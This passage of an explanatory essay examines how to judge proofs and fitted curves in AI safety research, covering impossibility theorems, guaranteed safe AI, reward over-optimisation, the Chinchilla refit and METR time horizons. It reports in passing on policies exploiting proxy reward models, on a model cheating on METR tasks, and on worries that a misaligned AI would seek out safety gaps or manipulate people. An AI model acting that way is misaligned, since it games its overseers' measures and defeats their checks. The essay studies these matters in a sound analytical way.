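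The proof also covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. It therefore applies to a tolerance of one failure in a billion only when m is at most 29. The threshold is 1.9 in a billion at m = 29 and drops below one in a billion at m = 30. Yao claims the opposite, that this tolerance falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however complex the policy. But those tests would cover only inputs like the ones sampled, and Yao argues that a highly capable AI system with misaligned goals would seek out the rare cases in which safety breaks down.

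Another theorem states that the safe settings of a neural network have "measure zero", meaning they take up no volume among all possible settings. This is false as stated. Suppose a network has one neuron with one setting, w. It takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, x − w), and any positive output is unsafe. The output is then unsafe only when x exceeds w. Even if safety requires w to be at least 0.1 above the largest input, every w from 1.1 upwards is safe, so the safe settings have infinite volume.

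The error in the proof is the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the network can always push its safety margin below the required level. If the margin is well above that level, a small change can't do this. Yao's arguments that training will never reach a safe policy, and that no finite data set can teach one, also rely on safe policies having no volume, so they are not independent proofs. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn policies met a safety threshold. The experiment uses a different definition of safety, but a random sample would practically never hit a set with no volume, so the experiment can't support the theorem in the way Yao claims.

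Yao also concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical", arguing that safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of possible failures, while developers use machine learning where nobody can write such a list. The conclusion follows directly from these definitions, which leave out any neural network with few inputs and a precise specification. Yet Yao cites Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying neural networks, as promising for specific, bounded problems.

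Some of the paper's simpler results are correct and worth knowing. For any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails on an input nobody tried. Learning about one-in-a-million disasters from experience takes millions of examples.

### Stability under small changes

In a second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao uses "safe" to mean stable, so that a tiny change in the input never causes a large change in the output. This is very different from the everyday meaning, because a chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions however users worded the request would count as stable.

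A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks of every size, that contains a close match for any continuous function. Yao argues that the family must include wildly unstable functions, and that any useful network must therefore be unstable almost everywhere. That doesn't follow, because developers deploy one network, and the family also contains very stable ones, including a network that always gives the same answer. To support this step, Yao cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network fail. They are good evidence that trained networks are often unstable, but they don't prove that every useful network must be.

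Yao also misapplies the formula, which is presented as a limit for large networks, to very small ones. For networks with two inputs and a tolerance of 0.001, Yao calculates a maximum safe size of about 0.00003 neurons, so even a single neuron would be too many. The output of a network with one neuron of the common ReLU type changes slope along a single line, and even there it doesn't jump. In a disc of radius 1, at most about 0.13% of the area lies within 0.001 of that line, but Yao's formula puts the unstable share at practically 100%.

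Yao derives a corollary about interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, from the main theorem. Any system that could completely explain all universal approximators would itself have to be a universal approximator, and would therefore be unstable and "uninterpretable". The paper therefore lists interpretability research as "self-defeating". But an unstable system can be easy to understand. A thermostat that switches at exactly 20 degrees reacts to the tiniest change at that point, and anyone can understand it. Interpretability researchers also don't need complete explanations of all networks, since a partial explanation of a particular network can be useful.

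This preprint names no journal or conference either. Even with peer review, readers would still need to check the quantifiers. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a journal article, uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that powerful enough AI models will be irreducibly unpredictable. Turing's theorem supports the weaker claim that every general method of prediction fails to predict the behaviour of at least one program.

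### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove that particular AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

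The world model has to cover all future effects that matter for the specification, but it can leave out the rest. If possible, it should "overapproximate" the relevant effects, which means including all that could happen and perhaps some that couldn't.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. The world model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between the robot and a person can then close at no more than 3 metres per second, or 1.5 metres in half a second. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres will therefore always stop before anyone touches it. The proof covers every path a person could take at up to 2 metres per second. But if someone runs at 5 metres per second, the gap can close by 3 metres in half a second, and the robot may hit them while still moving. The proof would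 still be correct, but the world model would be wrong about how fast people can move.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent verification here, because designers can choose a system that is easy to verify. A proponent makes this point in the comments on Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that "we don't need to verify general software".

Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is about the world model. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that scientists don't know what all human DNA does, and says that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress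 in microbiology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology, which a model would need to cover if an AI system might manipulate people.

Dickson also said the proponents promised failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, because a specification can include probabilities of harm and the aim is a measurable limit on risk. That answers the complaint about 0% but not the objection about modelling, because a limit of one in a million is also calculated inside the world model and fails if the model leaves out something important.

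The proponents' position is strongest in software, where people have written the rules of the environment. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the programme was in its infancy or "essentially vaporware", but expected AI to help with securing software. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small example in which his group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract the algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted code, so it applies to the network only if the two always give the same outputs.

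Since 2024, AI theorem proving has advanced more than world models have. The proponent who commented on Dickson's post was counting on AI systems reaching PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, and the AI-written proofs described earlier suggest that this was plausible. For world models, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and keep updating them. It cites research showing that a learned model can come with a measured error, which would replace part of an assumption with a measurement. But it presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents, so it is not yet evidence of a guarantee for an advanced system in an open environment.

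### From the formal object to the real system

Both kinds of proof need a linking assumption.

| Result | What "safe" means in the mathematics | What must be true of the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | The program never runs HarmHumans() | People need an exact verdict on every input, and blocking doubtful cases is unacceptable |
| Melo and colleagues | The judge accepts every output | The judge accepts only what people would accept |
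| Yao on universal approximators | Small input changes never cause large output changes | Instability leads to harm, and the deployed network is as unstable as the worst in its family |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | The system meets its specification in the world model | The model covers everything relevant that can happen, and the specification rules out the harms people care about |

An impossibility theorem covers a large class of systems, and it may not apply to a real system that belongs to a smaller, better-behaved class. Anyone relying on such a theorem should therefore ask whether designers could restrict the system. A safety guarantee covers only the events its model includes, so readers should ask what the model leaves out, because the guarantee may not apply if those events occur.

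Developers can check part of a guarantee's linking assumption while the system is running. The warehouse robot could measure how fast people move and slow down when anyone exceeds 2 metres per second. This is useful even to developers who have a proof, because the proof assumes that nobody moves faster than this, and only measurements can show whether that is true. One critic of guaranteed safe AI approved of such monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

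## Testing a formula fitted to data

When researchers can't prove how a system will behave, they often measure it and fit a curve to the results. A close fit is weak evidence for the formula by itself, because almost any flexible formula will match the points used to adjust it. The following questions, asked in order, test the formula more strictly.

1. What did the researchers measure, and does it stand in for something else?
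2. How many points do they have, and over what range?
3. Which rival formulas did they try?
4. How uncertain are the constants?
5. Can other people reproduce the fit?
6. Does the formula predict measurements that nobody used to choose or fit it?

The best evidence for a fit is usually that it passes a held-out test, which question 6 covers. That question comes last because a formula can accurately predict new measurements of the wrong quantity.

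### How Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation

The best-known fitted curves in alignment describe over-optimisation, in which pushing a proxy reward higher eventually lowers the true reward. They come from Gao and colleagues. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward over the starting policy follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

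where a and b are fitted constants (α and β in the paper) that differ between the two methods.

"True reward" here means the score from the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. This model was used to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest to test the proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

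The vertical axis therefore shows another model's estimate of quality. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which got −0.34, as one would expect from over-optimisation. But with n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which got 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

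The example also shows that the curves don't describe single questions, where the gold score jumps about. They describe averages over many questions.

Each pair of constants, a and b, applies to only one proxy. b falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. a also changes smoothly for best-of-n but hardly changes for reinforcement learning. These trends let a developer estimate the curve for a proxy of a new size without first optimising against it. The trends with the amount of training data are less clean, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were close to chance and off the trend. They disclose this and their reason is sensible, but the trend therefore applies only to proxies that have learned something.

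### A worked example

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3 for best-of-n. The curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b), or about 1.67. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.8 nats and an n of about 43. The gain there is a²/(4b), or 0.83. It drops to 0.66 at n = 1,000 and 0.16 at n = 60,000, and returns to zero at d = 3.33, when n is about 180,000.

One caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as a/2b, but a/2b is the position of the peak. In this example the peak is at 1.67 and its height is 0.83, so putting in simple numbers is enough to find the error.

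The experiments went up to n = 60,000, so the predicted return to zero lies outside the tested range. It is also far more sensitive to the constants than the peak is. If b is really 0.33, the gain reaches zero at an n of about 26,000, and if b is 0.27, at about 2.5 million. The best n also changes, from 26 to 83, but this matters much less because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Using n = 43 gives a gain within about 1% of the best possible in either case. The fit can therefore be accurate enough for choosing n but not for predicting when best-of-n becomes worse than doing nothing. Gao and colleagues discuss how a and b vary but give no standard errors for them in the text, so a reader can't tell whether an error of 10% is realistic.

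With the same constants in the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak would be at d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. This isn't a prediction, because the constants of the two formulas aren't interchangeable, but it agrees in direction with what Gao and colleagues found. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a policy and to over-optimise it. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods. A rule such as "stop at 3 nats" that was fitted to one method therefore can't be applied to the other.

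### Rival formulas and a held-out test

The best-of-n curve passed a held-out test. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. In the worked example, most of the fall happens between 6 and 10 nats, so a formula that fit only the earlier data could easily have failed.

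The evidence for the reinforcement-learning curve is weaker. The curve also extrapolated well from low KL divergence to high, but its form came from experimenting with all the data, including those at high KL divergence. The extrapolation can therefore show that the constants carry over, but it is much weaker evidence for the form.

Gao and colleagues tried alternatives to the logarithmic form. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they replaced log d with log(1 + d) to fix this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(a − bdᶜ), which has a third constant, c. The best fits made c small, and for small c the term dᶜ is close to 1 + c log d, so the curve was almost the same as the logarithmic one.

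The defect at d = 0 matters when someone uses the formula for a new purpose. Gao and colleagues use it to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimization. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k gain b × d × log k more than a single round covering d. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, a single round gains 3.1 points, four rounds gain 4.2 more than that, and a million rounds would gain 41 more than the single round. The benefit grows without limit because each round covers a smaller distance as k increases, and the formula's slope is wrong at tiny distances. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, but they don't know what it is.

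They also report that no formula they tried fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily, although the scores look like a straight line on the graph. Formulas fitted to the early part kept underestimating the scores further out. Readers have more reason to trust the formulas that fit when a paper also reports which ones failed.

### An axis computed from a formula

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence on the horizontal axis from n instead of measuring it. Their formula, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives only an upper bound when answers can repeat. Short answers like "A sponge" could well recur among 60,000 draws, and then the true divergence would be smaller than the plotted value.

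This error doesn't affect advice about n. Each n has its own position on the axis, so the same formula can convert the best-of-n curve back to a curve in n. The error matters when someone compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning, where KL divergence has to be calculated from the policies themselves, or applies the constants to a model that gives short answers.

### What later studies found about the shapes

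*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the logarithmic curve on methods that tune a model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. The curve fitted accurately, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but they give little reason to prefer the logarithmic curve over the quadratic in d, or the reverse.

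*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing. The proxies were language models that compare two stories and pick the better one, and the gold judge was a larger model of the same kind, with 32 billion parameters. The paper rated policies by Elo, the system used for chess players, based on the gold judge's comparisons. Some policies' ratings rose and then fell steeply. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter proxy peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by training step 460.

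They also fitted curves against KL divergence but didn't use them as evidence, because they could no longer fully reconstruct where the horizontal-axis values came from. Another of their fits had a high R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for. They caution that this doesn't make the formula a universal law, since its six constants were fitted to only 16 configurations. With fewer than three data points per constant, a formula can match the data closely and still predict new data badly.

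Their results also bear on a hypothesis in the original paper by Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would stand up equally well to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict with judges that answer straight away. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed story pairs, yet in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with lower peaks. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But accuracy on a fixed test evidently wasn't enough to predict which judge would train the better policy. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive, which is a reason not to generalise the ranking.

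Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction for the height of the peak. For each amount of preference data M, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. They compared their predicted shape, the square root of log M, with three others that also had two constants. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57% of the variation and growth with the square root of M for 80%, so the data rule out both. The data for this proxy don't distinguish the prediction from log M, although the noise-free results for the two larger proxies favour the prediction. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy, accounting for 95.4% of the variation against 95.1% for the prediction.

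This fit uses only the highest point of each curve, so it would be the same whether the reward then fell or levelled off. Together, these studies suggest that the rise and the diminishing returns are fairly general. The fall has appeared in several settings, but each used a model as the judge, and the evidence for its exact formula still comes mainly from the original experiments.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

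Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during training, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. The gold reward at any KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that under some conditions the penalty can't protect the true goal at all.

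Their proof depends on how fast extreme scores become rare. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer has a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Now change the policy so that one answer in 1,000 scores above 10,000 and the rest are as before. Answers that score above 10,000 average 15,000, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.02 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average still rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Still rarer, higher-scoring answers can raise the average by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

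This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ, each of the same two changes adds about 10 points and requires about 10 nats.

If the extreme scores are errors by the reward model, true value stays about where it was, because the policy still gives its old answers at least 999 times in 1,000. The theorem requires true value to have a light tail, since otherwise the rare answers might be extraordinarily good.

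The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under the usual penalty, in which case true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed cap on KL divergence, but support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

Their theorem about the good case assumes light tails and errors independent of true value. The last step of the printed proof assumes the limit it is meant to prove, but a short argument gives the result. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a number proportional to exp(proxy/β). If the proxy is true value plus error, exp(proxy/β) equals exp(value/β) × exp(error/β). When value and error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true value.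 The first favours better answers more strongly as the penalty weakens, so average true value rises without limit if true value has no ceiling.

It is essential here that the errors be independent of the answers' true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are middling ones with large positive errors, and the average true value never rises above a fixed limit, even when selecting for still higher scores.

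To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with both models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores for the chatbot's texts and the smaller model's scores for random strings both looked roughly like a bell curve, which has light tails. One test of the larger model's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

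Sampling can't reveal scores that occur once in a billion answers, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs directly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chatbot, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, which is nothing like catastrophic Goodhart. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They also measured the tail of the reward as a whole, whereas the theorem is about the error, which nobody can measure without knowing the true value.

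These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as optimisation increased, since it shouldn't fall when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, which is consistent with the first explanation. So far the theorem narrows down the possible causes of the fitted curve but doesn't explain it. Testing the two reward models for dependence would be more informative than testing more models for heavy tails.

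Capping rewards and penalties is a simple way to rule out heavy tails, but it removes important differences when the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. A trading system, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceeded the cap.

### Constants and error bars in the Chinchilla scaling law

Over-optimisation curves have had few independent replications. For a case where outsiders checked the constants themselves, one has to go to the best-known fit in machine learning, the Chinchilla scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published it in 2022 to help developers decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. They trained over 400 language models and used three methods to find the best division. The third fits the formula

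$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) tried to reproduce that third fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 points from a chart in the published PDF, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They first left out five points from models trained on very little data for their size, then repeated the fit with those points included. The table compares the results, with standard errors in brackets. The last row is calculated from the constants above it.

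| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit to 240 points | Refit to 245 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | 2.36 | 2.37 | 2.39 |

The three values of B differ by a factor of 30, but the predicted losses are almost the same. A larger β can offset the increase in the data term from a larger B, so the two can change together with little effect on the curve inside the tested range. A constant like B has no meaning by itself, and anyone who quotes it without the other constants, or builds a theory on its value, is likely to make a mistake.

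The differences matter for the decision the formula was meant to guide. With the original constants, the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's scale is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore be trained on 4.9 trillion tokens under the original constants and 1.4 trillion under the refit.

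The original error bars were an even clearer sign that something was wrong, and a reader could have seen it from just their width and the number of training runs. The best model size grows as a power of the computing budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from 240 training runs. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would need about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

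There were two causes. First, the software that adjusted the constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. It also stopped early in the repeated fits that produced the error bars, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were. A lead author on the original paper confirmed this. Second, the published text rounded β to 0.28, while the paper's source files gave a more precise value of 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data term about 13% too large.

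*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately varied the original analysis and found that its practical advice held up. The advice rested on three methods, only one of which was faulty. But even the corrected fit gives little guidance for much larger models. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

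Even when fitted correctly, the Chinchilla formula may not be the best one. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival on the same data. The two fit almost equally well, with an R² of 0.995 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.998 for the rival. On models larger than those used in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's prediction error was about three times the rival's, but in the most distant test the two errors were nearly equal. Readers could not have predicted either result from R², so a held-out test should resemble the extrapolation the formula will be used for.

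### What papers on scaling laws leave out

Outsiders could find the errors in the Chinchilla fit because the paper described its procedure and plotted its data. Many papers provide less than this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a formula. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the saved models. Most papers that stated how many data points they used for each fit had fewer than 50, and some had as few as four.

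In this survey, Li and colleagues count the over-optimisation paper among those that validated their formulas, but they found no description of its fitting method. Readers can't repeat the fit from the paper alone, so they have to rely mostly on the held-out test.

To test how much the unreported choices matter, Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to three sets of data, changing one choice at a time. Leaving out the largest models considerably shifted the recommended balance between model size and data. So did training every model at the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) instead of tuning it for each model. When they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for large compute budgets, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. Because the recommendation depended on which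 models were included, readers have reason to doubt an optimum close to the edge of the tested range.

The starting values for the constants also matter. Fitting software begins with a guess and improves it step by step. It can get stuck at a set of constants that no small change improves, even though a quite different set would fit better. Li and colleagues fitted the data recovered from the chart, starting from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, and got nearly the same constants back. A search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit. Someone who ran only the first fit would have reported that they had successfully replicated the published constants, even though those constants were wrong.

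## Extrapolating a fitted trend into a forecast

Two formulas that fit the same data well usually give similar answers within the tested range. Beyond that range their curves separate, and the data may not show which one to follow. The choice of formula can then affect the answer more than the measurements do. Also, nobody can run a held-out test of a forecast until its date arrives, and by then people may already have acted on it.

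The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon has grown quickly, and forecasters have extended the trend to predict when AI systems will do a month's work unaided or take over AI research.

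### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and uses an estimate where it has no reliable time. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its results. For a task that takes people a time t, the predicted chance of success is

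$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The constant h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula comes close to METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 17% on a 167-hour task, which is about a working month. The longest task in METR's set takes under 30 hours, so no measurement supports the 17% figure. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 1 hour 10 minutes on the same curve.

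Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and models are usually several times faster. The chance of success also isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

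### Four doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the models and tasks used in the fit. The first in the table comes from its original paper of March 2025. The other three come from METR's January 2026 release of a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The last column shows how long a horizon of 12 hours would take to reach 167 hours, which requires about 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)).

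| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to March 2025, original tasks | 786 days |
| 196.5 days | 2019 to late 2025, new tasks except for models before 2023 | 746 days |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 497 days |
| 88.6 days | Since 2024, new tasks | 337 days |

If we count from the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the fastest rate predicts a one-month horizon in about January 2027, and the slowest rate in the January 2026 release predicts it in about February 2028. Both forecasts assume exponential growth, so the gap of more than a year comes only from the choice of starting year.

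If the growth rate never changed, the longest window would be best because it has the most data. If growth sped up around 2024, including older models would make the forecast too slow. The shorter window adapts to such a change, but it rests on few models, and a couple of unusual ones can skew the slope. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and none for the doubling time since 2024.

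The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but says it probably has a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore measures a slightly different trend.

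A doubling may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate how long a task takes humans to how difficult it is for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. If Fithian is right, some of the rapid growth in that period came from the tasks, and extrapolating it would overstate the pace at longer lengths.

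### An uncertain starting point

The forecast also depends on the 12-hour estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the fastest rate in the table, reaching a one-month horizon would take 441 days starting from 5.3 hours and 119 days starting from 66 hours.

An error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same number of doubling times. If the true horizon is half the estimate, each later level is reached one doubling time later than forecast. An error in the doubling time shifts dates by more the further ahead the forecast goes. The starting point therefore matters most for forecasts of the next year or so, and the growth rate matters most for anything much later.

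METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions shows how much the estimates for the strongest models depend on the analysis. It describes a mistake METR had just corrected in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The logistic formula also distorts the estimate, because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, whereas real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% later. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when a model does better, so part of the original figure came from the formula.

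METR also tested how well other curves predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, which put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the usual estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. METR suspects this simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours makes the forecast date for a one-month horizon about 66 days later at the fastest rate in the table and 153 days later at the slowest.

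Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Time Horizon 1.1 lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, and only 5 of them had times measured on people. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers in an exam have usually had some luck. Correcting for this might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the correction. Most of these alternative analyses gave lower 50% horizons, and most stayed inside the wide confidence interval. METR thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

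More capable models soon made the shortage of long tasks worse. In its February 2026 progress report, METR called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this set are unreliable.

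METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is more than the number of doublings from 12 hours to a working month. Fitting a better curve can't resolve the difference, because it depends on what counts as completing a task.

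### How the trend performed in 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run rate implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

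Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious about the same result. He wrote that with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. That was a fair reading in April, because one high measurement near the edge of the tested range is weak evidence of a new trend.

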